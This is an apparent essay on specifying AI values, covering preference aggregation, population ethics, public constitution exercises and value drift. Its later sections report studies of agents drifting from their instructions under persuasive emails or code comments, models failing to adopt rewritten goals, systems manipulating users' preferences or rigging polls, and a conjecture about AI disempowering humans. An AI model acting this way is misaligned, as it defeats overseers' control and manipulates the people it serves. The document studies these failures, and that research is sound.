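In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on getting into college. Most of its customers are well off and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Suppose that 80 students each lose 1 unit by reading about a grant they cannot get, while 20 each gain 50 units. Mentioning the grant would bring a net gain of 920 units, but leaving it out would win a vote by 80 to 20.

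The Borda count also fails Arrow's independence condition. It gives a project one point each time a resident prefers it to another, and the three residents' projects tie. Suppose a cheaper, slightly worse ambulance is added, and everyone ranks it just below the good one. The good ambulance then gets 6 points, the theatre 5, the nursery 4 and the cheap ambulance 3, so adding an option that nobody would choose has changed the result. Similarly, the answers a company includes in its comparisons can affect which one its model learns to rank highest. Raters may also gain by being dishonest, for example by marking down the closest rival to the answer they want.

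The method can work in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the model's ranking will usually match average utility if disagreement acts like random noise of the same kind for every answer. That may be roughly true when raters judge whether an explanation is clear, but it is unlikely when an answer matters a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. In such cases, no method can reliably recover average utility from plain comparisons alone, because they do not record how much anyone cares.

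Gölz and colleagues measured how bad the result can be. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that raters sometimes choose the option they like less, but do so less often when their preference is stronger, so their mistakes contain some information about the strength of their preferences. There is less of this information when raters pick what they prefer more reliably (a higher β in the formula for noisy choice). When each rater makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2. If β is 10, even the best method may leave people with about a fifth of the average utility they could have had.

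A method based on a voting rule called maximal lotteries achieves this limit. The rule chooses an option at random, with probabilities that no other lottery would beat in a majority vote on average. For the three residents, this gives each project a one in three chance. That is fair, but it may be hard to explain to a grieving family that the ambulance lost a random draw. Standard training can do far worse than this limit, especially when developers also require the new model to stay close to the original one. These results describe worst cases, so they do not show how much ordinary users of a chatbot lose.

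A developer can at least keep a record of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. Half of their data came from raters who judged helpfulness, and half from raters who judged harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary scoring model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1 per cent of the time. When the researchers used the low end of the predicted range, this fell to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. Being cautious where raters disagree worked well here, but it would give the minority something close to a veto, even when the minority is wrong.

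### Eckersley's impossible populations

Eckersley thinks there is a deeper problem than Arrow's. Even a system that knew everyone's welfare exactly might have no acceptable way to rank outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The simplest of them can be illustrated with four possible futures for the town, where a welfare level of 1 is a life barely worth living:

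| Future | People | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 each |
| B | The same 1,000, and 1,000,000 more | 101 each for the first group, 1 each for the rest |
| C | 1,001,000 | 2 each |
| D | 1,001,000 | 3 each |

B seems no worse than A, because the original people are better off and the extra lives are worth living. C seems at least as good as B, because it replaces extreme inequality with equality and raises the total. D is better than C, because everyone in it is better off. So D must be better than A. But most people would say that the thousand splendid lives in A are at least as good as the million lives barely worth living in D, so at least one of these four judgements must be wrong.

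Eckersley argues that learning values from people does not avoid this problem, because the people supervising the system make the same four judgements when they compare the futures in pairs. He considers it irresponsible to build one of the unwelcome conclusions into a powerful system while people disagree so much about which to accept. He recommends making the system uncertain about its objective instead.

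The system could leave some pairs unranked, as Dearnaley's partial ordering does. It must then leave at least two of the four comparisons open, because any three would settle the fourth. Alternatively, it could assign each comparison a probability of being wrong. In a cycle of *n* comparisons, at least one of these probabilities must be 1/*n* or more, which here means at least 25 per cent. When the system can't decide between options, it could ask the council, look for a clearly better option or do nothing.

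Eckersley also conjectures that a powerful system that was certain of an open-ended goal would nearly always try to disempower everyone else, while an uncertain one would tolerate them unless they threatened a wide range of goals. The idea is attractive, but he does not prove it. A system that averaged over its uncertainty would again give every outcome a single score, and it could pursue that score as ruthlessly as any other. The safety comes from having the system stop and ask when the answer is unclear, which the designers have to build in separately. The council would then have to answer the question that the system could not.

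### What happened when companies asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the project was motivated by a growing consensus that developers should not be the only people deciding how language models behave. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers sought a representative sample but admitted only people with some familiarity with AI.

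The participants agreed on most statements, including ones about equal treatment, balanced information and access for people with disabilities. About half of the ideas overlapped with those in the constitution Anthropic had written itself. But the software that analysed the votes found two opinion groups, which disagreed over whether an AI should prioritise the common good or individual rights and liberty.

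Anthropic kept only statements that enough people in both groups supported, so the constitution included neither side of that dispute. A small model trained on the public's version was as helpful as one trained on the company's, and showed less bias on a standard test. Keeping only shared statements is a sensible way to find common ground, but it doesn't help a model when a resident's liberty and the town's welfare conflict, which is when the council would most want to know what people thought.

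OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a similar exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of several requests, and a model then ranked the same answers using the company's Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. They agreed most on honesty about uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

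The 80 per cent is encouraging but hard to interpret. Participants had to be able to read English, and OpenAI chose the requests. People judged each answer in isolation, without having to weigh erotica against children's safety, for example. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the proposed changes and adopted only some, so the public's role was advisory.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria that participants in the same study had rated or written for 986 requests. The criteria often conflict. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the answer should include relevant Islamic context, and another is that it should leave out religious commentary unless the user wants it. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per request, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant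 views.

In a test of the criteria on 982 people, individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60 per cent of the time, while the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75 per cent of the time. A crowd's preferences are easier to predict than an individual's because averaging hides much of the disagreement. A system that did well by the crowd's standard could still often disappoint individual users.

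Larger surveys have followed. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic had a version of Claude interview 80,508 of its users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears for AI. Sim reports in *81,000 People Share their Views on AI* that hope and alarm existed together within each person rather than dividing people into camps. The participants were volunteers who already used Claude, so even a sample this large cannot represent people who avoid it. In another survey, Anthropic asked 52,000 Americans about their biggest hopes and concerns.

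None of these exercises gave the public the final decision. Frazier (2026) proposes in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that 100 randomly chosen Americans study the subject for three months and then select three constitutions. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train a model on one of them. Unlike a survey, this group could decide questions that still divide people, and choosing three constitutions would leave room for different views. Nobody has tried the proposal, and the group would still need a voting rule.

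### Who counts?

Like Yudkowsky's CEV, each of these methods requires someone to decide beforehand whose values to combine. A town council might combine the values of everyone who lives in the town, but it would still have to decide whether an immigrant family counts from the day it arrives, and whether people downstream count when the town pollutes the river.

People who are not yet born cannot answer a survey. Eckersley warns that pooling the preferences of living people could lead to a "dictatorship of the present", in which later generations' interests never prevail. Drives are more useful than opinions here, because nobody knows what people will think about politics in a hundred years, but they will almost certainly need clean water and want their children to be safe.

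The council must still decide how much weight to give future residents. If the town has 10,000 people and a new generation replaces them every 25 years, another 400,000 will live there over the next thousand years. If everyone counted equally, the living would make up about 2 per cent of the total, and the system could impose great sacrifices on them. The Japanese town of Yahaba took a more modest approach in 2015, asking some residents to plan as if they were living in 2060. They gave more attention to long-term problems than residents who planned as themselves, but they were still guessing on behalf of people who could not correct them.

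Leaving animals out is hard to justify. A sow tries to stay alive and protects her piglets, and much of the evidence that human drives are inborn comes from experiments on other mammals. If the residents count because they have these drives, pigs should count for something too. The council could exclude pigs because they do not search for meaning, but newborn babies do not either. It could also say that humans count because they are human, but this reason does not come from the drives. Sarma and Hay observe that the line between animals people love and animals they eat is far from obvious, and that on a farm people may love and eat the same animal.

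The weight matters a great deal even if it is small. Suppose a slaughterhouse outside the town kills 200,000 pigs a year. If the system counted a pig's death as a hundredth of a person's, the pigs' deaths would count as much as 2,000 human deaths a year in a town of 10,000, and the system would put closing the slaughterhouse ahead of buying the ambulance. If the weight were zero, the system would have no reason to spare the pigs even a painful death, unless the residents minded.

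## What happens when values change and the specification does not

Residents who give pigs no weight today may have grandchildren who find that shocking. If the council has fixed the weight at zero, its system will keep using zero. According to premise 5, this should not be a serious problem, because a specification built on drives stays right as people and AI systems change.

*Value drift* is a growing gap between what a system pursues and what people value. In the pig example, the gap grows because people change and the specification does not. It can also grow because the system's behaviour changes. For example, the council may tell the clinic's system to book the sickest patients first, but after months of angry messages the system may start booking whoever complains most. The system can also change the people it serves. It might recommend so much television to lonely residents that they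 stop wanting company, and then record them as satisfied.

### A specification written in 1800

In 1800, English courts could hang someone for stealing five shillings' worth of goods from a shop. A married woman's wages belonged to her husband, and British ships legally carried enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. An AI system that enforced the accepted views of the time would have preserved all of this. Some people already objected and eventually persuaded others, but a capable system working against them might have prevented this.

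Gallup found that 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958 and 94 per cent did in 2021. A specification based on majority opinion in 1958, and never updated, would now contain a view that few Americans hold.

Values can also change for the worse. Jews had equal citizenship throughout Germany from 1871 and lost it in 1935, so a specification fixed in 1925 would have protected them. The council therefore cannot assume that its own values are right or that later ones will be better.

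### Do drives last longer than opinions?

A defender of premise 5 can say that these examples are about opinions. The English of 1800 feared death and loved their children as people do now, and an instruction to keep people alive and help them raise their children would not have mentioned slavery. Dearnaley similarly assumes that the genetically inherited part of human values has changed little in the 300,000 years since our species appeared, so it would hardly matter which generation an AI took it from. This is plausible, since even a fairly quick genetic change, the spread of the ability to digest milk as an adult, took thousands of years.

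The same drive can lead people to do different things. For centuries, many Chinese mothers bound their daughters' feet, which was painful and crippling, because a girl with unbound feet might not find a good husband. In a rural county south of Beijing that the sociologist Sidney Gamble studied, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to zero in 1919. Thirty years is far too short for mothers' genes to have changed. They presumably loved their daughters as much as before but no longer believed that love required binding their feet.

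A system that learned in 1889 how parents in that county cared for their daughters would have ordered bandages to bind their feet. To do better, it would have had to keep revising its understanding of what satisfies the drive to care for children, even if the drive stayed the same. The drive also doesn't settle whose children count. Enslaved parents loved their children too, yet a system instructed to help families could have followed that instruction by helping a slave owner bequeath those children to his sons.

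Genes may also start to change faster. Dearnaley argues that superhuman AI would probably bring genetic engineering and brain implants that could change much of human nature. In one example, he assumes for the sake of argument that psychopathy is mostly genetic and affects 2 to 4 per cent of people. If doctors could edit the genes responsible in infants, the great majority of people would probably want them to, and within a few generations there would be no psychopaths. Dearnaley thinks he would approve, but he is uneasy because the AI would have permanently changed the population whose values it serves.

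In another example, engineers alter people so that they can dehumanize only groups that have already dehumanized others. Wars would become much rarer. Most people today might welcome both changes, but the altered people would then judge the next proposal. A long series of welcome changes could lead to a result that nobody alive today would accept.

He sees one possible limit. If people want to be able to survive the collapse of civilisation, some of them have to stay fit for life as hunter-gatherers, which would preserve much of human psychology. He admits the limit is weak, because people could take a monthly pill that altered their values and return to normal when the pills ran out.

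### Agents that wander from their instructions

An AI's behaviour can drift much faster, within a single task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the available shares made it impossible to do both. Over 30 trading quarters, the models received news stories and emails containing arguments for the other goal but no orders to switch to it.

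The researchers compared the share of the budget that a model invested in line with its goal with and without this pressure:

drift = share without pressure − share under pressure

A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a drift score of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, average scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to pursue profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal through more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting. The researchers suspect that models become more likely to continue patterns in the record of a task as that record grows longer.

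*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and firmer instructions. GPT-4o mini still drifted, but the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. When the newer models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually recognised the right goal but struggled to pursue it. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 recovered, but only GPT-5.1 did so consistently across the study's tests.

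This matters to a town that replaces its system every few years, because each new system will read the old one's records. If the old system habitually booked whoever complained most, its successor might treat that as normal practice. The evidence for this is limited, since the researchers ran each fund test only ten times, and inherited records had a quite different effect in a simulated emergency room. The models also all date from 2024 or 2025, and the improvement between the two studies suggests that such results soon go out of date.

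Models can also drift more readily towards some values than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models a series of 12 programming tasks and one rule to follow throughout. One such rule was to pass on users' records without anonymising them, which an agreement allowed. GPT-5 mini never broke this rule with no comments favouring privacy in the code, but broke it nearly every time with them. When another rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, it was breaking the rule in all ten runs by the ninth task. When the values in the rules and comments were swapped, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly drifted.

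The models seem to have moved towards values they learned in training, except for Grok Code Fast 1, which gave up a rule protecting privacy when the comments argued that raw data was more useful. Some of the violations may have been reasonable. The strongest comments claimed that the legal department had just banned using raw data, and a careful programmer might also have stopped following the older rule. But anyone who can edit the code can write such a comment, whether or not it is true.

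A specification built on drives could have the same problem. If the council gave survival absolute priority, but training had taught the model to respect patients' decisions, the model might follow the council at first and then drift back to respecting those decisions over the following months. This is a guess, because Saebo and colleagues tested only three pairs of values, all involving privacy or security. Many residents would welcome this drift, but the council could no longer predict what its system would do.

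### Values that shift during training

Developers also retrain their models, which can change the models' values before the council has given them any instructions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small open models through the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the topic, and two of the researchers agreed with it on 92 per cent of a sample of 100.

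Most of the change came early, when the models learned to imitate example answers. Training one Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its average probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. The probability came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of artificial examples, hardly changed its neutrality but raised its support for immigration by 15 points. The answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, so the Llama model probably learned to do the same.

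The next stage, in which models learn from comparisons between answers, usually changed their values less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets express nearly the same values, so the comparisons teach a model little about which values to prefer. Still, one of the three methods they tried raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. When they built a dataset in which the two answers expressed clearly different values, this stage could reshape a model's values too.

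A small model's answers about immigration are weak evidence of how a large model would run a clinic. But the results give the council a good reason to test its system again after every update, even if the specification hasn't changed.

### Preferences that an AI can influence

The organist practises in the church every evening. The town's system could leave her alone, or it could coax her into spending her evenings watching short videos, which she would come to love. Suppose that the two options have these values:

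| | By her old values | By her new values |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 5 | 5 |
| Coax her | 1 | 10 |

Leaving her alone is better by her old values, but coaxing her is better by her new ones. Whichever the system does, she will afterwards think it chose well.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of such cases. In the usual model, a single reward function scores whatever happens. In theirs, the score also depends on θ, the person's current "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI's actions help determine what θ will be next:

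reward at time *t* = R(what happens at *t*, judged by θₜ)

Suppose the system adds up the organist's ratings for each day. Coaxing her scores 1 on the first day, when she still has her old values, and 10 on each later day, while leaving her alone scores 5 every day. Over one day, leaving her alone scores higher, by 5 to 1. Over two days, coaxing her scores higher, by 11 to 10, and the advantage grows with each further day. A system that plans more than a day ahead and treats her opinions as something it can change will therefore manipulate her without being programmed to. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have this incentive.

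They compared eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count. Applied to the organist, these give different answers:

| What the system goes by | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Her values at each moment | Coaxes her, if it looks two days ahead | Rewards changing her |
| Her final values | Coaxes her | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Her initial values | Leaves her alone | Can hold her to values she would outgrow |
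| The values she would have had without the system | Leaves her alone | Does not help her improve on them |
| Her values at each moment, but without altering them | Leaves her alone | May do almost nothing |
| Her values now, ignoring later effects | Leaves her alone | Misses slow harm |
| One set of values chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose |
| Only what every set of values she might come to have rates at least as highly as doing nothing | Leaves her alone | Often allows only doing nothing |

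Following her initial values can also go badly wrong, even though it looks safest here. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that follows this ambition pushes him into a life he comes to hate, then keeps him in it because his earlier self wanted it.

We also cannot tell from the numbers whether a particular influence is good. Suppose a bored boy would rather be left alone, but a teacher coaxes him into learning the organ, which he comes to love. The boy's table could be the same as the organist's, but most people would thank the teacher. Carroll and colleagues similarly found that they could make an influence seem sinister or desirable by changing the story without changing the mathematics.

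People face this puzzle without AI too. *Choosing for changing selves I* asks which of her values a person should use to decide whether to adopt a child or emigrate, when either choice may change what she cares about. If there is no agreed answer for one person's life, the council should not expect to find one in a formula. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* asks that AI systems neither change people's values in illegitimate ways nor prevent legitimate changes. This is a sensible aim, but somebody still has to decide which changes are legitimate.

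Dearnaley found the same gap in value learning, where a system could satisfy people by changing what they want. He compares such a system to a person whose goal is to wear the latest fashions. She replaces her clothes every year without changing that goal. The system would have a reason to make people's values simple and easy to satisfy.

### Evidence that models change people's minds

Carroll and colleagues' model is theoretical, but experiments have shown that language models can influence opinions. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant set to favour one side, which affected both what they wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

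Such influence can also be good for people. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced by about 20 per cent, on average, people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had accepted, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The model persuaded people by giving evidence against the theory, and a rule against all influence would have forbidden this.

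Influence can also run in a loop, from people to an AI and back to people. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot asked people whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and people chose "sad" slightly too often, 53 per cent of the time. A program trained on their answers chose it 65 per cent of the time, and other people who worked with the program then became more likely to choose it too. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues looked for a similar loop in records of real conversations with chatbots and found that the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped after the release of new versions of GPT.

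That drop may have other causes, since new versions also attract new users with different tasks. The experiments are stronger evidence, but they measured opinions and judgements over minutes or months. Nobody has yet shown how years of daily conversation with an AI affect the values that people would defend on reflection.

### Locking values in or letting them change

Unless designers fix some of an AI's values, such as the belief that torture is bad, they cannot predict what it will want after great changes in technology and in its own understanding. But fixing those values prevents moral progress, and the AI may break when the world no longer fits its concepts. Byrnes calls this the value drift dilemma in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* and finds both options intuitively unacceptable.

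He describes a related dilemma about teaching an AI with a process that labels its actions as honest or dishonest. If the AI keeps learning from the labels, it will eventually reach situations, perhaps involving new inventions, in which the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If it stops, its own ideas will keep developing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did.

Byrnes tentatively prefers to let the AI keep learning rather than lock its values in. He points out that people already live this way, since no generation can fix the values of the next. He also expects an AI to look ahead and protect the values that matter to it. As with Hinton's caring AI, this protection is reassuring only if the AI's values are good to begin with.

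The comparison with human generations is also less comforting than it sounds. Human values usually change slowly and differently from country to country, so one country can see another's mistake and avoid it. A single AI system used everywhere could change people's values in the same direction within a few years, leaving no unaffected country for comparison. The council does face a dilemma, but it doesn't have to resolve it the same way for every value. It could make a ban on torture very hard to change and leave the weight it gives to pigs open to revision.

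### Ways to keep a specification open to correction

The simplest remedy is to review the specification on a schedule. Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that the dead could not govern the living. A council could similarly let its specification lapse every five years unless the residents renewed it. This has an advantage over letting the system update its account of their values every day because, as Tzeng and Dignum note, people often compromise a value for a while and then return to it. In their example, an honest employee withholds something from a client during a negotiation because her manager told her to. A system that updated every day might conclude that she no longer cared about honesty.

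A timetable works well when people change for their own reasons, but much less well when the system has changed them. After five years of videos, for example, the organist would vote to keep the system. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining a system on people's current preferences may not free them from its influence, because people it has influenced may ask for more of the same.

The council might therefore limit the system's influence. It cannot forbid influence altogether, since any useful system affects people. Chess programs changed how people think about chess, although nobody designed them to. It would be more practical to forbid particular methods, such as deception and flattery. That would stop many abuses and still allow a model to argue against a conspiracy theory. However, honest recommendations alone might be enough to win over the organist. The council could also ask a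 few hundred volunteers to deal only with human staff for a year, and check whether their values and those of other residents moved apart. The comparison would be rough, because the volunteers would still talk to their neighbours.

Dearnaley considers a penalty on distance. The system would serve people's current values but lose points as these moved away from the values people held just before superhuman AI:

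score = satisfaction of current values − *k* × distance from the earlier values

If *k* is zero, nothing restrains the change, and a very large *k* locks in the earlier values. Dearnaley does not know how to choose *k*, and he thinks it presumptuous to give one generation such authority over all later ones. Averaging over everyone who has ever lived would be less presumptuous, but only about one in 14 of those people is alive now, so the average would bring back many old prejudices.

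Another remedy is to keep the system uncertain about its goal. But *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) points out that a system that is learning values already has some, and these can give it an incentive to manipulate what it learns. Suppose the town's system assigns equal probability to residents wanting a library and wanting a funfair, and that it could achieve 1 unit of value with a library but 3 with a funfair. Honest polling gives it an expected value of 2. If it can word the poll so that the funfair wins, it gets 3.

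Armstrong shows that designers can fully solve this problem for systems that assign probabilities to the possible goals. Roughly, they have to make sure that the system cannot expect to gain by steering the answer, for instance by having it treat a rigged poll as no evidence. This protects the council from a system that misreports a fixed fact about what residents want. It helps much less if the system makes residents actually want a funfair, because an honest poll would then give the answer that favors the system.

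All these remedies work only if people can change the specification and the system follows the change. Developers already treat their own documents as revisable, but editing the text may not be enough. In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote its instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, although the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually did. Until a system passes such a test reliably, the council should restart it after every amendment, without the record of its actions under the old rules.

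The council also has to decide how hard it should be to pass amendments. Sweden changes its constitution only if parliament passes the same amendment twice, with a general election in between. A town could use this rule for its most important protections, including its power to switch the system off, and change the rest by a single vote. The delay would give residents time to recover from a sudden enthusiasm that the system had encouraged. But it would also keep an unjust law in force for a few more years after most people had turned against it.
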